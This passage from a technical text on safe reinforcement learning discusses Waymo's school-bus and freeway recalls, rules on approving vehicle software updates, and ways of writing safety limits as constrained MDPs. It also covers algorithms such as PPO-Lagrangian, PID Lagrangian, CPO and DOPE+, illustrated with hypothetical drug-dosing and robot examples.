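A self-driving car company has to validate each new version of its software before release, and it can't rely on crash statistics alone because serious crashes are too rare. It then usually releases the version in stages, so that a new fault reaches only some of the cars at first. However, this leaves the other cars running with old faults for longer.

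Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had both problems with school buses. The evidence comes from its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking a school bus it had stopped for, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

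The old feature caused this behaviour only after the new predictions fed into it, so tests of the changed component alone might well have missed the fault. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. On 30 October it decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. After validation, it updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, but no collisions.

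In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the school bus violations occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Freeway construction zones have been even more disruptive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, updated the fleet from 16 to 29 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The company lost more than five weeks of normal freeway service, in addition to the engineering work.

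The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways because of the recurring fault, even though Waymo says they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 vehicles, though it did not yet have a remedy.

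A second recall on the same day went more smoothly, as Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. It is too early to tell whether the fix will hold.

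### Rules on changing the software

The US federal government does not approve driving software before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires a recall when they or NHTSA find a safety defect. States can add their own conditions, as California has. A company can therefore release a new policy quickly, but it faces serious consequences if the policy is faulty.

Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. A later software change could make the approved design out of date. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addresses this problem for cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates, and has been in force since January 2021. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that manufacturers must pass an audit of their update management system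 and be able to prove at any time which software version runs on which type of vehicle, and whether an update affects the approval. If an update fails halfway, it must be possible to restore the previous state, according to the testing company UL Solutions.

Like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, this lets the manufacturer make routine updates without a new review, but a change that affects the approval has to go back to the authority.

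On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the vehicles in service and report on their performance. The safety management system must be audited and cover the driving system's whole life, and virtual tests must meet strict credibility standards (UN News, 2026).

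This approach suits learned policies better than a fixed driving test would, because a policy could pass a short list of manoeuvres and still mishandle an encounter with a school bus. But the rules for updates need more work. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* shows that the working group behind the regulation listed system updates as a topic for future consideration. A company that wants to retrain its driving policy every week can't yet be sure how smoothly approval will go.

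### How robots differ from patients

Engineers can return a robot to its starting position and test several methods from there. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested every method from the same 50 starting positions, and success rates differed by at most four percentage points between repetitions. No hospital could treat the same 50 patients under several policies, starting from the same condition each time. Medical trials need many patients partly because people differ and doctors can observe the result of only one treatment at a time in each patient.

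Software is also easy to copy, so thousands of cars can run one policy, and data from one car can help improve all of them. But the cars also share any fault in the policy. Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect. Hospitals that shared a dosing policy would face the same risk, but a fault might be harder to notice because a bad dose could harm some patients and not others.

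Robots are also easier to simulate than patients. An engineer can weigh an arm's parts, measure its motors and calculate much of its motion from ordinary mechanics, although friction and contact are harder to reproduce. No comparable measurements predict how a patient in septic shock will respond to norepinephrine over the next three days. A robot can therefore make many of its worst mistakes in a simulator, while a treatment policy depends much more on records of the treatments doctors chose.

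Self-driving cars fall between laboratory robots and medical treatment. A robotaxi company can repair a car and reload its software, but it can't undo an injury to a pedestrian. A laboratory can reasonably install a new policy every day and accept a few broken grippers to learn faster. A robotaxi company can work that way in simulation or on a closed track, but on public roads it needs limits and release checks closer to those of a hospital.

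## Writing the limits as a constrained objective

A training algorithm can enforce a limit only if the designer defines a quantity to compute and the maximum value it may take. The designer must also decide whether a limit on harm applies to the average patient, to each patient or to each moment of treatment, because a policy that meets one of these limits may badly violate another.

### The constrained Markov decision process

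A CMDP keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary MDP and adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$ and a cost limit $d$. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average total reward per trajectory under policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ the average total safety cost:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The task is then

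$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

For the norepinephrine infusion, the safety cost could be 1 for each step at a dose of 0.3 or more, because the risk of heart rhythm disturbances rises with the dose. With $d = 2$, patients may spend an average of at most two steps (eight hours) out of 18 at such doses. One patient can spend much longer at these doses if others spend less.

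A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit. The policies that meet every limit form the feasible set. Kushwaha and colleagues assume this set is not empty, but a designer has to check that, because no policy could meet a limit such as keeping lactate below 2 mmol/L from the first step.

Sometimes nobody knows the right value of $d$. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of new drugs and cars on unfamiliar roads. Its algorithm estimates the limit from noisy samples it observes while operating. A cautious version assumes the true limit is stricter than the estimate, which reduces the reward somewhat. Learning the limit by experience seems more practical for cars than for drugs, where it could mean poisoning somebody.

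### Limits on totals and on single steps

An average limit works well when a hospital or factory needs to limit only the total. If nurses have time for an average of two dose changes per patient per day, one patient can have four and another none. Gear wear also averages out because the same gears bear all of it.

It works badly when each trajectory has its own budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Suppose the battery holds 50 kWh, and the car needs 30 kWh on half of its trips and 70 kWh on the other half. The average is exactly 50, so the policy meets an average limit, but the car runs out of power on every second trip. The battery calls for a limit on the total in every trajectory:

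$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) = 1$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit in a tiny problem where each move to the left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy moves left five times and then stops. If only average damage is limited to 5, a policy that moves left with probability 5/6 each time also earns 5 on average, but it causes no damage in one run out of six and more than 10 units in about 13% of runs.

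The steadier policy's actions must depend on how much damage it has already caused. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a general way to do this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at $d$ and falls by the safety cost of each step. Without discounting, the total safety cost stays within $d$ if and only if no step's safety cost exceeds the remaining budget.

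Other limits must hold at every single step:

$$c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ with probability 1}$$

Kushwaha and colleagues put motor torque, drug doses and a car's distance from obstacles in this category. Exceeding a torque limit even once can permanently damage a robot. A limit can also change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

The policy sets the dose directly, so a designer can enforce a maximum by removing all higher doses from the set of actions. The policy affects blood pressure only indirectly, and some patients respond weakly to a higher dose, so no policy could guarantee every patient at least 65 mmHg at every step. Because no policy could satisfy a hard limit on pressure, the designer would have to limit the time below target or the probability of a dangerous fall instead.

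A limit that applies at every step can still be a limit on an average across patients. Wachi and colleagues also list a form that caps the expected cost at each step. If the cost is 1 when a patient's pressure is below 55 mmHg and the cap is 0.05, then 5% of patients may be below 55 at any given step. If these are different patients at each step, 90% of all patients could fall below 55 at some point in the 18 steps.

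Medical studies can have the same problem. Yan and colleagues added safety limits to keep patients out of dangerous states during treatment, but their formal constraint limits only the average total safety cost across patients, so it cannot guarantee that every state is safe.

### Limits on probability and on the worst cases

Some events are impossible to rule out, but a designer can require them to be rare:

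$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$$

This form suits limits on robot falls, severe low blood sugar and deaths. It is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds this expected number, so a policy that keeps the expected number below $\delta$ also meets the probability limit.

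Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, instead of the probability that a patient ever becomes unsafe, can be needlessly strict. If 4% of patients become unsafe and each stays unsafe for five steps, the probability is 0.04 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.20. With a limit of 0.05, the designer would reject this policy even though its probability is within the limit.

For an event that ends the trajectory, such as death, the two numbers are equal. An ordinary CMDP with a cost of 1 on failure then expresses the limit exactly, if the designer does not discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a death at step 18 would count 0.17 times as much as a death at step 1, so a policy could meet the limit partly by delaying deaths.

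Averaging over time makes the limit too lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole trajectory is safe with the average probability of being safe at each step, and notes that meeting this relaxed limit is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If every patient is in danger for exactly one step out of 18, the average is 94%, but no patient is safe for the whole treatment.

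In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot and a drone. Their theory covers probability limits, but using one directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the algorithm can learn little from a single yes-or-no result per run. They therefore assigned a cost to each unsafe step, plus a small cost for coming close to the boundary.

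When harm is rare but severe, a designer may want to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If $C$ is the total safety cost of one trajectory, $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)$ is the average of $C$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. Suppose two policies both give patients an average of two hours at a high dose. Under the first, every patient has two hours, while under the second, 95 patients in 100 have none and five have 40 hours. The CVaR for the worst 5% is 2 hours under the first policy and 40 under the second.

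Kushwaha and colleagues recommend CVaR for rare, severe side effects, but CVaR usually requires specialised algorithms because it does not fit the linear structure of an ordinary CMDP. It also needs a lot of data, since 1,000 trajectories include only 50 from the worst 5%. CVaR adds little when harm is a yes-or-no event. If 3% of patients die, the CVaR for the worst 5% is 3/5 regardless of which patients die.

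### How an average limit can fail patients

Suppose a hospital can choose between two policies. Policy A has an average reward of 10 and harms 20% of patients. Policy B has an average reward of 6 and harms 2%. The cost limit is 5%, so A breaks it, while B leaves some of it unused. But a CMDP also allows randomised policies. If the hospital gives each patient A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the limit requires

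$$0.20\,p + 0.02\,(1-p) \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Using A one time in six gives an average reward of $\tfrac{1}{6}\times 10 + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 6 = 6.67$, the highest of any mixture of the two that stays within the limit.

Out of 600 patients, 100 would receive A, which would harm 20 of them, and 500 would receive B, which would harm 10. The total of 30 is exactly 5% of the patients. If all 600 received B, only 12 would be harmed. The mixture raises the average reward by 0.67, but it harms 18 more people and exposes one patient in six to four times the permitted risk.

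Doctors also randomise treatments in clinical trials, but they do so because they don't know which is better. Here the hospital would already know that A is ten times as likely to cause harm. Some patients might accept that risk for the higher reward, but a coin toss would assign treatments regardless of their preferences.

This problem can arise in any CMDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the best policy may have to randomise, and that deterministic policies can do much worse. With one constraint, randomising in a single state is enough. For the infusion, the policy might randomise only when a patient is at 58 mmHg on a dose of 0.2.

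The right probabilities also depend on which patients arrive. In the post's two-state example, the best probability of taking the cautious action in the risky state rises from 1/3 to 2/3 when the share of trajectories starting there rises from 60% to 75%. A mixture that meets the limit in one hospital could therefore exceed it in another with sicker patients. According to the post, it is also hard to explain randomised decisions or hold anyone accountable for them, in autonomous driving as well as on websites.

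A limit on the probability of harm would not exclude the mixture, because the mixture's probability of harm is exactly 5%. To exclude it, the hospital needs to change which patients the average covers. It can do this by requiring each policy that a patient might receive to meet the limit on its own. Only B meets this requirement, and its reward of 6 is 10% less than the mixture's.

Even without coin tosses, a fixed rule can concentrate harm in one group, such as patients with complex sepsis. The hospital can address this by applying the limit to each group $g$ separately, so that $J_c(\pi \mid g) \le d$ for every group, but this protects only the groups it defines.

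For a robot, the original mixture may be acceptable. If "harm" means a worn gripper pad and A finishes the job faster, the owner pays the average cost and has little reason to care which runs cause the wear.

Excluding randomised policies also makes the problem harder to solve. When the transition probabilities are known and randomised policies are allowed, linear programming can solve a small CMDP efficiently. But deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

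### Is a penalty in the reward enough?

Many engineers avoid constraints altogether and subtract a penalty for harm from the reward:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

A serious argument for using a single reward comes from Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of one reward can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the conditions under which this is true. If a single reward can express the goal, a designer needs only the right reward and can use any standard algorithm.

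The theory of CMDPs seems to support this view, because it also turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) proves for discounted CMDPs that if some policy meets the limit with some margin, the highest value of $L$ under the best multiplier equals the best reward attainable within the limit.

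In the hospital example, A scores $10 - 0.20\lambda$ and B scores $6 - 0.02\lambda$, before adding the constant $\lambda d$. They tie at $\lambda = 4/0.18 = 22.2$, where both score 5.56. Adding $22.2 \times 0.05 = 1.11$ gives 6.67, the reward of the best mixture. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit from 5% to 6% would raise the best reward by $22.2 \times 0.01 = 0.22$.

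Penalties can also work in practice. When Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat, a standard algorithm with a penalty was about as safe as their constrained method and performed about as well, as long as the penalty's weight was suitable.

The difficulty is finding that weight, as the hospital example shows.

| Penalty weight | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred policy | Patients harmed |
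|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.00 | 5.60 | A | 20% |
| 22.2 | 5.56 | 5.56 | A, B or any mixture | 2% to 20% |
| 25 | 5.00 | 5.50 | B | 2% |

No penalty weight makes the mixture that harms exactly 5% score higher than every other mixture. At the weight that produces the tie, all mixtures have the same score, so an algorithm that maximises the penalised reward could just as well return A. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that choosing the right weight is enough.

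The right weight also depends on the dynamics. Suppose patients in a second hospital respond less well to B, so its reward is 4 instead of 6. A and B now tie at a weight of $6/0.18 = 33.3$, so the weight of 25 that selected B in the first hospital selects A here and harms 20% of patients. A 5% limit on harm rules out A in both hospitals.

Theory narrows the search for the weight only a little. Jain and colleagues show that the best weight cannot exceed the largest possible total reward divided by the widest margin by which any policy meets the limit. If the reward counts steps on target out of 18, and B's margin of 0.03 is the widest, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 600, which is 27 times the true value.

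Penalties can also miss the best acceptable policy when the hospital rules out choosing between policies by coin toss. A policy C with a reward of 6.5 that harms 5% of patients would be the best choice within the limit. But at a weight of 22.2 it scores only 5.39, below both A and B, and no other weight gives it the highest score. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of fixed penalties. A weighted sum can miss the best solution whenever the curve of reward against harm dips below a straight line between two of its points, which often happens when the policy is a neural network.

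Ramirez and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a good penalty weight. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used an adjustable multiplier instead, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid came that close. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy at the limit, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came nearest to it. A finer search might well have found a good weight, and this was a classification task with no trajectories. But each extra attempt requires a full training run, which takes far longer for a robot than for a classifier that trains in six seconds.

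Accountability is another reason to write the limit down. An engineer who lowers the weight from 25 to 20 raises the harm rate from 2% to 20%, yet the change looks like routine tuning. Raising a written limit from 5% to 20% would be much harder to hide from a hospital committee or a regulator.

Constrained methods still need tuning. In a small simulated test by Jain and colleagues, two constrained methods with proven guarantees varied widely in reward and violations when their settings changed. A policy can also stay within a limit on its training data but exceed it on new patients, although policies trained with penalties have the same weakness.

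Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences without a clear threshold, such as passenger comfort and ordinary gear wear. A maximum dose or a limit on collisions has a clear threshold and should be a constraint.

### Adding the price of changing an action

The action switching cost fits into a CMDP if the designer adds the previous action to the state. A safety cost in a CMDP can depend only on the current state and action, but the switching cost also depends on the previous action. Suppose two patients at 58 mmHg both receive a dose of 0.2. One was on 0.1 and the other on 0.4, so the first patient's dose rises by 0.1 and the second's falls by 0.2. If the state contained only blood pressure, the two patients would have the same state and action but different switching costs.

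With the larger state $\tilde s_t = (s_t, a_{t-1})$, the cost is well defined:

$$c_{\text{switch}}(\tilde s_t, a_t) = \lvert a_t - a_{t-1} \rvert$$

The infusion's state already includes the running dose. A six-joint robot arm needs six more numbers in its state, the last command to each joint. For a limit on jerk, the previous command is enough if the policy commands acceleration, but the state needs the last two commands if the policy commands velocity, because acceleration is then itself a difference between commands.

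The designer can then limit the average total change per trajectory or cap each change. A cap is simple to enforce but can delay urgent treatment. Suppose the dose may change by at most 0.1 per four-hour step, and a patient with a pressure of 50 mmHg is on a dose of 0.1 but needs 0.4. The patient gets 0.2 now, 0.3 after four hours and 0.4 after eight. The designer could lift the cap when the pressure is dangerously low, or instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each change, which would still allow a large change in an emergency.

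### Why a cap on policy replacements does not fit

A hospital might also want to replace its policy at most $M$ times. Unlike the other constraints, this one restricts the learning process rather than any single trajectory.

Suppose the hospital treats six patients, three with policy A and three with policy B. It replaces the policy once in the order AAABBB and five times in the order ABABAB. If each patient receives the same policy and responds the same way in both orders, each patient's trajectory has the same rewards and safety costs, so the totals and averages are also the same. A limit on those costs therefore adds the same penalty for one replacement as for five, whatever its multiplier.

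Adjusting the multiplier during learning can cause extra policy replacements. In the hospital example, policy A is better at a multiplier of 22 and policy B is better at 22.5, so small adjustments in this range could switch the preferred policy back and forth.

The cap therefore belongs to the problem of choosing the whole sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ for $K$ patients:

$$\min \; \text{Regret}(K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_k \neq \pi_{k+1}\} \le M \quad \text{and} \quad J_c(\pi_k) \le d \text{ for every } k$$

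The last condition applies the limit throughout training and afterwards. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the choices a designer must make.

Adding up violations across patients would also be too lenient. Zuo and He measure safety during learning by a sum in which policies safer than the limit offset those that break it. In the hospital example, five patients on B, each three percentage points below the limit, cancel one patient on A at 15 points above it, so the sum allows the same unfair mixture, spread over time.

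In principle, a designer could treat learning as a larger decision process. Its state would include the deployed policy and all the data collected so far, and its actions would be to keep the policy or replace it. A multiplier in that process could set the penalty for each replacement. But the number of possible data sets is enormous, so practical algorithms use simpler rules for when to replace a policy.

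### Which form to use for each limit

| Limit | Mathematical form |
|---|---|
| Maximum dose or motor torque | $a_t \le a_{\max}$ at every step |
| Distance from people and obstacles | $\text{distance}(s_t) \ge d_{\text{safe}}$ at every step |
| Battery charge | $\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ in every trajectory |
| Time with low blood pressure or low urine output | $J_c(\pi \mid g) \le d$ for every patient group $g$ |
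| Death, severe low blood sugar or a robot's fall | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{event}) \le \delta$, for each group of patients where it concerns patients |
| Rare but very long exposure to high doses | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ |
| Staff time for dose changes | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq a_{t-1}\}\big] \le d$, with $a_{t-1}$ in the state |
| Sudden jump in a dose or motor command | $\lvert a_t - a_{t-1} \rvert \le \Delta$ at every step, with $a_{t-1}$ in the state |
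| Passenger comfort or ordinary wear | Penalty $-\lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)$ in the reward |
| Number of policy replacements | $\sum_k \mathbf{1}\{\pi_k \neq \pi_{k+1}\} \le M$, outside the CMDP |

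## Training a policy that respects a safety limit

A safety limit specifies what the finished policy must satisfy, but a training algorithm may go through thousands of policies before it finishes, and any of them could act on a patient or a robot. Some algorithms let these policies break the limit and correct them afterwards. Others try a policy only once the data show it is safe, and still others correct unsafe actions one at a time.

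### Raising a penalty until the limit holds

The Lagrange multiplier gives the simplest method. Instead of searching for a penalty weight by hand, the algorithm adjusts the weight during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average safety cost $J_c$.
2. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (J_c - d)\big)$.
3. Update the policy's parameters $\theta$ on reward minus multiplier times cost: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta \big(J_r - \lambda J_c\big)$.

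Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the score fastest, and the two $\eta$ are step sizes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint and notes that standard algorithms need only small code changes to use one. The best-known algorithm modified this way is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy method.

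The weakness of this method is that the multiplier adjusts late. Suppose a norepinephrine policy is allowed to keep patients at high doses for at most 8 hours on average, and it starts at that limit with a multiplier of 0. The reward favours higher doses, which adds 3 hours to the average each round, while each unit of the multiplier subtracts 1 hour, so a multiplier of 3 would hold the policy steady. After each round, the multiplier rises by 1 for every hour above the limit and falls by 1 for every hour below it.

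| Round | Hours, plain update | Multiplier, plain update | Hours, with proportional term | Multiplier, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

With the plain update, the policy returns to its starting point after six rounds, and the cycle repeats forever. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it is still at 6 in round 3, when the policy has already returned to the limit. The policy then becomes needlessly cautious, the multiplier falls to 0, and the hours rise again.

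The average over the cycle is exactly 8 hours, although patients in rounds 1 and 2 get 11. This matters because proofs for such methods often cover only averages. Jain and colleagues show that, for small tabular problems, the average violation over $T$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates. Cautious rounds can offset dangerous ones in their measure.

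### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Their remedy comes from the PID controller, which engineers use in everything from ovens to aircraft. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that set the multiplier:

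$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The three gains $K$ set how strongly the multiplier responds to each term. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

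The right-hand columns of the table use $K_P = K_I = 1$ and $K_D = 0$. The first violation now raises the multiplier to 6 instead of 3. Once the policy returns to 8 hours, the proportional term falls to zero and the multiplier drops to 3, the value that keeps it there. Patients still get 11 hours in round 1, because the multiplier rises only after a violation.

The derivative term can help there, since it responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. In one of the simulated tasks, it removed the overshoot that remained under the other two terms. But the gains have to be chosen carefully. If $K_D$ is 1 in the norepinephrine example, the hours run 11, 5, 8, 8 and then 11 again, so the oscillation returns.

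Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also object that PID gains rarely transfer from one task to another. Their method continuously estimates whatever else is pushing the cost up or down and cancels it. It also tightens the limit gradually. If a policy starts at 16 hours and the real limit is 8, the target after time $t$ is $8 + 8(1+t)e^{-t}$, assuming the cost was steady at the start and the tightening speed is 1. The target is then 13.9 hours at $t=1$ and 9.6 at $t=3$. On simulated benchmarks, the method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% and the average cost by up to 67%, with competitive rewards. Tightening the limit gradually is sensible in a simulator, but on a ward it would mean planning to exceed the real limit for a while.

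A single multiplier also can't enforce a limit that applies in every state, because some states need a much higher penalty than others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. It stabilises training by adding another penalty term and fitting the network to target values with supervised regression.

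Lagrangian methods are easy to apply because they need no model of the patient or robot. But they don't prevent violations during training, because the multiplier rises only after a policy has broken the limit. Wachi and colleagues warn that online methods may take many unsafe actions before they converge, which is one reason to start by training offline on existing records.

### Keeping each update small

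Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit before each update instead of after it. It predicts how a change $x$ in the policy's parameters would affect reward and cost, and picks the best change that keeps the predicted cost within the limit:

$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + b^\top x \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12\, x^\top F x \le \delta$$

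The vectors $g$ and $b$ hold the estimated effects of each parameter on reward and cost, respectively. The matrix $F$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions. The last condition defines the trust region, the range of small changes within which the predictions are reasonably accurate.

Suppose the current norepinephrine policy averages 7.4 hours at high doses, and the designer can change two things about it. Giving larger doses just below the pressure target adds 3 steps on target and 4 hours at high doses per unit of change. Raising low doses sooner adds 1 step on target per unit and no hours at high doses. The trust region allows a total change of length up to 0.5.

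If the algorithm ignored the limit, it would change the two by 0.47 and 0.16. Patients would gain 1.58 steps on target but spend 9.3 hours at high doses. CPO instead changes them by 0.15 and 0.48, which gains 0.93 steps and brings the predicted time at high doses to exactly 8 hours. CPO changes the direction of the update, whereas a Lagrangian method would first have exceeded the limit and then raised the penalty.

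The prediction is a straight-line estimate from noisy samples, so the real cost may be slightly above 8. Stooke and colleagues therefore say CPO guarantees that the constraint is nearly satisfied. They also note that CPO needs a time-consuming search at each update, and that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

CPO needs no model either, but an untrained policy is usually far outside the limit, and CPO's small steps keep it there longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated chemical reactor, and it failed in all of the first 100 training episodes. CPO may be more useful for improving a policy that already meets the limit with some margin.

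CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are on-policy methods, so they also have a high policy switching cost. In one task, Stooke and colleagues made 500 updates in about 7 million simulated steps and continued training to 40 million steps, which at that rate would produce roughly 2,900 policies. If a hospital took a week to approve each policy, approving them all would take about 55 years.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

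A program can keep every policy within an average limit while it learns, provided it starts with a safe one. It then assumes that uncertain rewards and costs are both higher than estimated.

DOPE+, an algorithm by Yu and colleagues, works this way for problems small enough to write as a table of states and actions. For each step, state and action, it estimates the safety cost as

$$\hat c = \bar c + R + U, \qquad R = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{N}}$$

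where $\bar c$ is the average cost observed so far and $N$ is the number of observations. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps, $K$ is the number of trajectories, and $\delta$ controls the allowed chance of error. $R$ allows for noise in the observed costs. $U$ allows for errors in the estimated transitions, and it also shrinks as data accumulate.

With 20 states, five doses, 18 steps, 1,000 patients and $\delta = 0.01$, $R$ for the infusion is 0.44 after 100 observations. An observed cost of 0.10 for a dose is therefore treated as at least 0.54. $R$ would fall to 0.04 after 10,000 observations.

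Pessimism alone would stop the program from learning, because untried doses look expensive and would stay untried. DOPE+ therefore adds a bonus to uncertain rewards:

$$\hat r = \bar r + \frac{H}{d-d_b}\,(3R + U)$$

up to a fixed maximum, where $d_b$ is the average cost of the safe starting policy. Before each trajectory, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward whose pessimistic cost stays within $d$. The bonus leads the program to spend its spare safety budget on actions it knows little about. It is larger when $d_b$ is close to $d$, because there is then less room to explore.

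Yu and colleagues compare the guarantees of several algorithms, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The violation in the table counts only trajectories whose policy exceeds the limit, so trajectories with safer policies can't offset them.

| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Bound on total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/\,(d-d_b)$ | 0 |
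| DOPE | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,(d-d_b)$ | 0 |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,(d-d_b)$ | 0 |

With 18 steps and a gap of 1 between the limit and the starting policy's cost, the regret bound for DOPE+ is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ times that of OptCMDP, which allows violations. If the gap is 0.5, the ratio doubles. These are worst-case bounds, so the difference in practice could be much smaller.

The guarantee holds with high probability, but it depends on a strong assumption. The program must be given a strictly safe starting policy and that policy's average cost. Ordinary care could serve as the starting policy if hospital records show that it meets the limit with some margin. The program doesn't need the transitions in advance because it estimates them from its own data.

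"Zero violation" also refers only to each policy's average cost, not to the cost for every patient.

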